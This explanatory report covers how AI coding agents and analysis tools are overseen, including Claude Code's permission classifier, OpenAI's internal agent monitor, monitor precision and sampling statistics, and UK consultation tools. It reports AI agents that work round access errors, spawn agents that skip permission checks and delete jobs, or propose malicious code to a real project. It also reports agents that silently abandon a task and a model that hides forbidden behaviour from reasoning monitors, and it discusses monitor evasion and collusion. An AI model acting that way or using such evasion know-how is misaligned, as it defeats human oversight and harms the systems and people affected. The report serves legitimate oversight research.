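On average, false positives alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, or after about 235 with only the first stage. Three false blocks in a row would be very unlikely if errors were independent, but errors often share a cause. According to Anthropic's guide, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company.

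The rule counts all blocks equally, however serious the action. If the agent tries once to delete a database and is blocked, the user sees a notification but the agent keeps working. The agent may also succeed before the count reaches three. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). If the classifier always treated similar attempts the same way, the figure would stay at 17%. The real figure is probably between the two, because the classifier's decisions vary. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

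The rule has become weaker for unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, since nobody was there to ask. By late November, Anthropic's guide said that the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent continues, unless the operator has set up another way to request approval. Since 4 December, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), unattended runs have finished with an error code if auto mode was unable to check an action. The code alerts the operator to missing checks, which are a different problem from repeated refusals.

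### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

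Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher overall rate whenever the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

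Some users also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. One of them, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will involve more chances for serious damage, regardless of which mode catches more of it. There could also be a bias in the other direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default, and longer sessions would give the agent more chances to do harm.

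Outside researchers have also got past the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The rate for unseen attacks alone may be slightly higher, since the new version would miss about 8% of them if the old one missed 12%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so these rates don't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

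Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode had little to prevent, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even with permission checks switched off.

### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests that had a clear purpose but unclear limits. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone. For each request, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes, including 142 to things not on the list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

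| Unsafe changes | Attempted | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Made by editing project files, unchecked | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The exemption for file edits explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it often edited the file that listed them, which was inside the project folder. But the classifier also missed most of the unsafe changes it did check, and it blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

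The tasks differed too. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and someone had recognised in each case that the agent went too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say the two miss rates are not directly comparable and that the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the tasks.

Yang and colleagues found another reason when they repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. Nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit. A careful human reviewer with the same information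 might have approved the deletion too.

This is only a partial defence of auto mode, since losing files does the same harm whether or not the rule protecting them was written down. Anthropic also says that the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and gives a vague request to clean up old branches as an example of what it would block. By that standard, a request that doesn't say whose files to delete should lead to a block or a question.

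Both the classifier and the agent made far fewer errors when the request stated what the agent could change. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating these limits to each request and had the classifier judge the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions that it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When they reran the tasks from the start with the added sentence, the agent attempted no forbidden actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be.

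It is unclear whether the classifier improved between April and November. It missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it checked in April and 54% (13 of 24) in November, but with so few actions the 95% interval for November runs from about 35% to 72%, which includes the April rate. The agent may have improved more, since it sent the classifier 24 forbidden actions on these tasks, compared with 91 in April, although the two studies labelled actions differently.

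A stronger model did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 actions to one. But the new model refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### From preview to default

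Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team subscribers, with business and developer accounts to follow within days (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor (Aleinikov, *Claude Code Modes Compared*, 28 September 2026). In late October, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans.

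As of December 2026, manual approval remains the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Unattended runs also start in manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise. In that mode, Claude Code denies any action in an unattended run that needs approval, unless the operator has arranged for something or someone to approve it. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

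The companies that Vorwerck describes have added their own limits. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

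Willison draws a different conclusion from the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode allowed 11% of dangerous commands. He wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a wrong decision by the classifier would matter less.

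## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

OpenAI uses a monitor to review each session of its staff's coding agents after the session ends, whereas Claude Code's classifier judges an action before it runs. OpenAI disclosed the system in March 2026, after five months of use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some of the company's systems, read the documentation and code behind its safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards.

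The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was among OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It reads the whole conversation, including the instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. It also reads the agent's chain of thought, the text in which the model works out what to do next. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see most of this material, so OpenAI's monitor has more evidence but is also more exposed to misleading text. For example, an agent's reasoning may show that it understood a restriction and tried to get around it, when its commands alone could look like a mistake.

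The monitor assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and people review the more serious cases. If an agent does damage at the start of a four-hour session, the alert may arrive four and a half hours later. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is asynchronous supervision, because people can affect only what happens afterwards. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the system more useful and could eventually allow checks before actions run.

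### Five months of alerts

In those five months the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these conversations came from red-teaming, where staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden aim of its own.

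If there were 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000, or about seven a day. Even if every alert were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be only 0.005%. The count is much weaker evidence of what the monitor missed. By the rule of three, finding no scheming in 20 million runs would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, but only if the monitor recognised every case it read, and it might not recognise a hidden aim.

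Most of the behaviour OpenAI found resembles what Anthropic calls overeager. One agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent, though they did not stop, so an alert that comes too late for one run can still improve later ones.

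People can disagree about what an alert means even with the full record. In one session, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with orders to delete security keys. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to extreme confusion, but some readers of the disclosure thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest, which might amount to 20,000 runs out of 20 million, comes mainly from custom or local set-ups that could be riskier than ordinary ones. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is'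 account of a document Anthropic had just published, the company discovered these agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic also monitored a smaller share of its traffic, checking 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools. In late August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents.

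### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents complete 20 million runs and one in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless runs | 20,000 | 19,979,800 | 19,999,800 |
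| Total | 20,180 | 19,979,820 | 20,000,000 |

Only 180 of the 20,180 alerts are true, a precision of 0.9%. This monitor's false-positive rate is one-twentieth that of the insurer's monitor described earlier, but harmful runs are a thousand times rarer than the insurer's misfiled letters. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 3,360 hours, enough to occupy four people for the five months. They would read about 112 alerts for each harmful run they found. To raise precision to 50%, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0009%.

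Testing can miss this problem. If half the test runs were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so scores that depend on precision are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, has seen such a difference with the monitor it built for its employees' AI agents. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the malicious tasks and raised no false alerts on the 260 harmless ones. In daily use, it processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, and analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. The test result didn't rule this out. By the rule of three, no false alerts in 260 harmless tasks is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%,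 or about 115 false alerts per 10,000 harmless sessions.

### Reducing the number of alerts that people read

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the score at which the monitor sends one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that, in practice, this threshold is set by the number of alerts people can review. A higher threshold also misses more harm. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, one detection system caught 69% of bad cases when it could flag up to 20% of legitimate sessions, and 26% when the limit was 1%. For a company with 20 million runs, even a 1% rate would mean 200,000 false alerts.

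Raising the threshold also cannot remove false alarms on harmless runs that receive the monitor's top score. If the monitor gives 0.05% of harmless runs that score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 10,000 harmless runs out of 20 million.

A second automated review can tell some of these cases apart, particularly if it reasons for longer or has more information. If a second review of the invented company's alerts worked as well as the second stage of Claude Code's classifier, it would keep about 1,000 of the 20,000 false alerts and 160 of the 180 true ones. Suppose it also rated 100 false alerts and 100 true ones as serious.

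| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the first reading | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after the second reading | 160 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Rated serious | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The second reading reduces the reviewers' work from about 3,360 hours to 193, but the company now misses 40 of the 200 harmful runs instead of 20. Severity levels don't reduce the total number of alerts, but they let the company interrupt someone only for the 200 serious ones, a little over one a day, and leave the other 960 for a weekly review. If people stop reading the less serious alerts altogether, the company misses another 60 harmful runs, so it should at least have people check a random sample of those alerts.

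Uber's system also has two stages. A cheap AI model clears sessions that look obviously harmless, and a second model investigates the rest, looking up known attacks, company policy and the source code of tools. On the test set, the first stage settled 41% of tasks by itself. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the second model, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to about 81%, but the system also raised two false alerts and cost 29% more. The first stage had therefore cleared some attacks that the second model could recognise.

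Anthropic's monitoring also uses a second stage to filter out false positives, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is. That is manageable, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful runs the filter removed.

Even after filtering, Uber's monitor raised more alerts about exposed passwords and access keys than analysts could review, and by the time an alert appeared, the secret had often already left the company. Uber added a pattern check that blocks such text before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 distinct secrets that this check flagged, 206 were real.

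### What makes an alert usable

A reviewer first needs to know the possible harm. From an alert that reads "the agent may have copied customer records to a public server", the reviewer can tell why the case matters and how urgent it is, whereas "suspicious command, severity 3" leaves them to work out what might go wrong.

The alert should then give the evidence, including the steps in the trace that caused concern, the user's original request and any refusal the agent met. If it contains only the monitor's summary, the reviewer can do little except agree or disagree with it. It also helps to know who was running the agent. At Uber, 17% of alerts concerned real but non-malicious activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. A note that a test was under way would let a reviewer close such a case quickly, provided the note comes from a record the agent can't edit.

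Reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Low precision makes this mistake more likely, because someone who has just closed 100 false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. When Anthropic used automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains its models, some human reviewers wrongly rejected flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

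An alert should also list what the reviewer can do, such as revoke an access key, restore deleted files or pause the agent, and name one person who has the authority to do it. Otherwise, several people may see the alert and each assume someone else is handling it. Sometimes the named person needs the authority to stop more than one run. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not captured. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

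Finally, the alert must make clear whether the agent keeps running while the alert awaits a response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent. OpenAI's monitor reports on sessions that have already ended, so the reviewer must deal with effects that may still be spreading. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a stricter arrangement for its test environments. If a classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This gives the reviewer time to think, but every false positive ends a legitimate task. At the invented company's rate of 0.1%, 20,000 legitimate tasks would be ended this way.

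### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, AISI had given them internet access, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring raised an urgent alert on the morning of 28 July about unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

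The response was quick, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it after the fact because the institute had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now introducing one that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. The safeguard that worked was a maintainer of the open-source project, from outside AISI, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

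The alert led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs, combining automated scans with expert reading, and found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in the flagged run and nine others. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

### A model that watches its own kind

Some readers of OpenAI's disclosure objected to the company using its latest AI to monitor itself, because if a model began to scheme, another copy might choose not to report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that the company should watch for and measure collusion. But the researcher argued that the strongest models currently make the best monitors on balance, partly because the main problem is agents obsessed with finishing the task, or appearing to. OpenAI also has several monitors read every run, including some based on older models.

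That answer addresses collusion better than it addresses shared blind spots. Even without colluding, a monitor trained similarly to the agent may fail to flag the same problems, such as working around an error message. Older models from the same company may share the weakness, so several readings could provide less protection than their number suggests.

Another reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that the agent would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning because current models seem to reason in readable text and have little control over that reasoning. The researcher also said that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks, including training models to obscure their reasoning, was a high priority.

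METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers some support for this reply. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed safeguards at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its researchers played the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are the equivalent of an AI agent's chain of thought.

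The protection works only while the chain of thought reflects the model's real reasoning. Anthropic discovered that in a fraction of training runs it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote there, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August document, Claude Mythos Preview had the most exposure of this kind and was noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. The comparison involves only a few models, which also differ in other ways, so it can't establish the cause.

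Another concern was that publishing the coverage rate might help a future model evade the monitor, but the OpenAI researcher thought it more important to make monitoring normal across the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August document to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

### Testing a monitor against what people already know

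OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as some they had not. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. For example, if employees had reported 30 interactions and the monitor had caught them all, that would put its miss rate below about 10%, but only for cases as easy to notice as those.

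Staff can also test a monitor with synthetic attacks, which are records they write to include harmful actions a misbehaving agent might take. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though the company says the test is easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

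GovAI also notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters may discard some flagged attacks before anyone sees them. The invented company could truthfully report a 90% catch rate even if only 80% of harmful runs reached a reviewer. If reviewers wrongly dismissed a tenth of those, 72% of harmful runs would lead to action. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers and how many the reviewers escalate. It also wants them to publish the share of traffic monitored and the delay before detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones.

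### Estimating what the monitor misses

Even a realistic synthetic attack tests only for behaviour that somebody imagined. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes how Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent had concerns about the task, stopped looking for new methods and recorded its decision in a notebook that the agents shared. Others followed its example. The automated scores still looked normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook.

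A random sample of unflagged runs, like the insurer's sample of unflagged letters, can reveal such failures and how common they are, because the monitor doesn't influence which runs people read. But detecting very rare harm would require an enormous sample. At the invented company, 20 harmful runs are among almost 20 million unflagged ones. Reviewers who spent 500 hours reading 3,000 of these would almost certainly find nothing. They could conclude from the rule of three that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged runs are harmful, which still allows for up to 20,000 harmful runs. Since the monitor caught 180, as far as the reviewers could tell, it could be catching less than 1% of all harmful runs. The same sample works much better for common failures. If agents evaded restrictions in one of every 500 unflagged runs, the reviewers would expect to find about six cases.

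Reviewers can learn more in the same time by sampling suspicious groups more heavily. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed runs are among 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers draw 2,000 of those at random, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with about 0.2% if they draw 2,000 from all the unflagged runs. Since they read a tenth of the group, each miss they find counts as ten when they estimate the group's total. They still need to sample the other runs, because a harmful run that the monitor gives a very low score will not be near the threshold.

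*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar problem in testing automated graders. A random sample of 100 items may include only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Deliberately including more defects makes the estimate steadier, but the results then need reweighting to represent normal work.

OpenAI has also tried using AI judges to examine conversations between people and its models in which the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Users appeared unable to notice some of the problems the judges found. Selecting conversations this way is efficient for finding unknown problems, but it can't by itself show how common those problems are overall.

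A company can also have software reread its records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that its original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, but it could still have missed an incident that left none of those signs.

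Random checks can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The setting that disabled them also stopped them from recording what they would have flagged, so nobody was suspicious when no alerts appeared. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. Excluding red-teaming, the model flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If staff had regularly sampled a few conversations and checked that each had a filter result, they could have discovered the fault within days. They could also have periodically sent a known violation through the system to check that it triggered an alert.

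## Checking samples of AI analysis in British public consultations

British government departments have used two AI tools to sort the public's answers to consultations, and people supervise the tools largely by checking samples of their work. In a consultation, a department publishes its plans and invites anyone to comment. Some consultations receive more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read some of the responses, list the recurring themes, and then go through the rest to record which themes each one mentions.

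The Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult for use across departments. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Checking only a sample of the output suits both tools because departments mostly want to know how many people raised each theme. If a tool misreads one person's answer, the count for a theme changes by one, whereas an error in an AI summary of an asylum interview could harm the person interviewed.

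### How the tools find and assign themes

Consult draws up a list of themes and then assigns them to responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, describes a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model judges whether each response agrees with the proposal, then goes through the responses in batches and lists the themes it finds. Further steps merge duplicate themes and remove wording that takes a side. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The model then rereads each response and assigns every theme that applies.

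Policy officials revise and sign off the list of themes before Consult uses it. Reviewers can then open a response, see the themes Consult assigned as ticked boxes beside it, and change the ticks they disagree with.

CAT works in a similar way but repeats more of the steps. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), Google's Gemini models read the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and a further step merges the themes they find. CAT also lists "golden insights", points that few people make but that may matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and add, remove, merge or reword themes. Several models then determine by majority vote whether each theme applies to each response.

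The department requires people to review CAT's list of themes but lets them decide whether to check which themes the tool assigns to each response. It considers the list more important because the tool can't assign a theme that is missing from it. The department also treats the counts as rough proportions, because respondents choose to take part and so don't represent the wider public.

In a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Consult rarely signalled that a theme was missing from the list. It could mark a response "Other" if the response gave a reason that no theme covered. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Consult used this label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times, although some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes.

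The reviewers later realised that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult had produced and then condensed. They had seen both lists during sign-off, and concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more and changed them less. They also found sign-off tiring, partly because they feared they couldn't correct the list afterwards. In later versions of Consult, officials choose themes from the long list.

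### What the F1 score measures

Both evaluations report an F1 score, which combines precision, here the share of assigned themes that are correct, with recall, the share of correct themes that the tool assigned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

In an example from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a reviewer thinks a response mentions themes A and C, and Consult assigns only A. Consult's one theme is correct, so precision is 1. It found one of the two themes, so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. This is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average, which would be 0.75. The Incubator calculates F1 for each response and averages the results, leaving out responses with no themes.

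"Correct" here means only that the reviewer chose the theme. Swapping the reviewer's and Consult's answers would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged. F1 can therefore also compare two people's answers without assuming that either person is right.

### The Pathways to Work evaluation

The largest test of Consult used the Department for Work and Pensions' Pathways to Work consultation on reforming disability benefits and employment support. The consultation ran from 18 March to 30 June 2025 and received 47,983 responses, according to FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation*. The department wanted evidence from a sample before deciding whether to use Consult on all the responses. 125 people checked 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions, and after it closed, one reviewer per question checked a further 200 answers.

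| Phase | Answers checked | Comparison | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Double review | 17,000 | Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

In the single review, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. They took a median of 19 seconds per answer and spent more time on longer answers. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because its themes matched a reviewer's more often than two reviewers' themes matched each other.

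This kind of baseline is necessary because even careful people disagree about what a response means. But the scores of 0.710 and 0.816 come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two phases. Clearer themes would help any two readers agree, and nobody measured how well two people agreed when using the revised list.

The same evaluation shows how much scores can depend on the review phase. Consult also sorted answers sent through a campaign website. The double review was the only phase that compared people and Consult on the same campaign answers, and Consult did slightly worse. The reviewers' F1 score with each other was about 0.48, while Consult's scores with them were about 0.46 and 0.42. In the single review that followed, Consult's score was about 0.86.

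Agreement between two people can also be a low standard. In an earlier test, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. The two advisers matched each other's themes 62% of the time, and Consult matched the senior adviser's themes equally often. Consult would therefore be as good as a person by the Pathways to Work standard. But the two advisers matched the senior adviser 70% to 73% of the time, so Consult did worse than both. The test used an older version of Consult and gave no credit for partly correct answers.

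### Whether sorting errors change the findings

Policy officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. The Incubator for AI therefore ranked the themes for each question twice, once by how often Consult assigned them and once by how often the reviewers did. Across 140 themes, a theme's place in the two rankings differed by half a place on average. No theme differed by more than three places, and only four differed by more than two.

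The ranking of themes can stay the same despite many individual errors if the errors affect all themes about equally. Reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times, so by their standard Consult assigned too few themes. If it undercounted every theme by a tenth, the order would not change.

Errors that cluster on one theme can change how themes rank. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329, so B replaced A as the most common theme. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged, but although the three themes were the same, their order was different.

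The Pathways to Work ranking also leaves out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. The Incubator excluded them because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places. Excluding them is reasonable for describing the main findings, but the half-place average therefore doesn't measure how well Consult counted less common views.

### Checking for drift

A tool that works well on early responses may do worse on later ones if people start writing about different things. This is a form of data drift, in which new data differ from the data used to test a system. The risk arose in Pathways to Work because the department had to generate themes before the consultation closed. After it closed, a single reviewer checked Consult's assignments for 200 responses to each question. The share left unchanged was still 73%, and the F1 score was slightly higher than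 before.

With 3,400 answers in total, the 73% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a large overall decline would have been obvious. The margin for a single question is about six points, so a moderate decline there could go unnoticed.

The check is also weak evidence about new themes. A theme that appears in 1% of responses has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200 (0.99^200). If it does appear, the reviewer has to mark "None of the above", an option for answers that the list doesn't cover. Reviewers used it for 4.5% of answers in the single review, but the Incubator for AI doesn't give the share for the check after closing. A rise in that share would be the most direct sign that the list was out of date. Sampling only late responses would also make the check more sensitive, since early ones can't show drift.

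The tool can also change. The Department for Transport found that small changes to CAT's instructions affected its results, and the department had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it changed models. A check of one version is therefore limited evidence about later versions.

### How many responses to read to find a missed theme

CAT's reviewers must decide how many responses to read before relying on the list of themes. They have good reason to read some, because in a blind test CAT found only 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%), and on one question it found 57%. Another AI model judged which themes matched.

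To recommend a sample size, the Department for Transport simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes. For each one, it recorded whether a random sample of responses contained at least 95% of the themes. It then fitted a statistical model to the results and used the model to build a calculator. In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and no response contains more than five themes. The calculator's recommended sample is 120 responses, enough to be 95% confident that every theme appears at least once.

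A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that each of the 15 themes appears in exactly 5% of responses. A randomly chosen response lacks a particular theme with probability 0.95, so *n* responses all lack it with probability 0.95^*n*. The chance that at least one of the 15 themes is absent can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 15 × 0.95^*n*. To keep this at 5%:

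15 × 0.95^*n* = 0.05

Dividing by 15 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(300) / −ln(0.95), or about 112. With only one theme to find, *n* would be 59, close to the 60 that the rule of three gives. Looking for 15 themes roughly doubles the required sample because there are 15 chances to miss one.

| Share of responses with each theme | Sample for one theme | Sample for 15 themes | Reading time for 15 themes |
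|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 112 | 1–6 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 283 | 3–14 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 568 | 6–28 hours |

The reading times are per question and use the department's figure of one to five hours per 100 responses. If all 15 themes each appeared in 1% of responses, someone who read 120 responses would miss four or five themes on average. In the department's consultation on booking driving tests, questions drew an average of 25,600 responses each, so a theme at 1% would represent 256 people.

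The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises a theme after seeing it once, but a single complaint among 120 responses may look like one person's opinion. If reviewers need to see a theme twice, they would have to read about 155 responses to be 95% confident of finding all 15 themes when each appears in 5% of responses.

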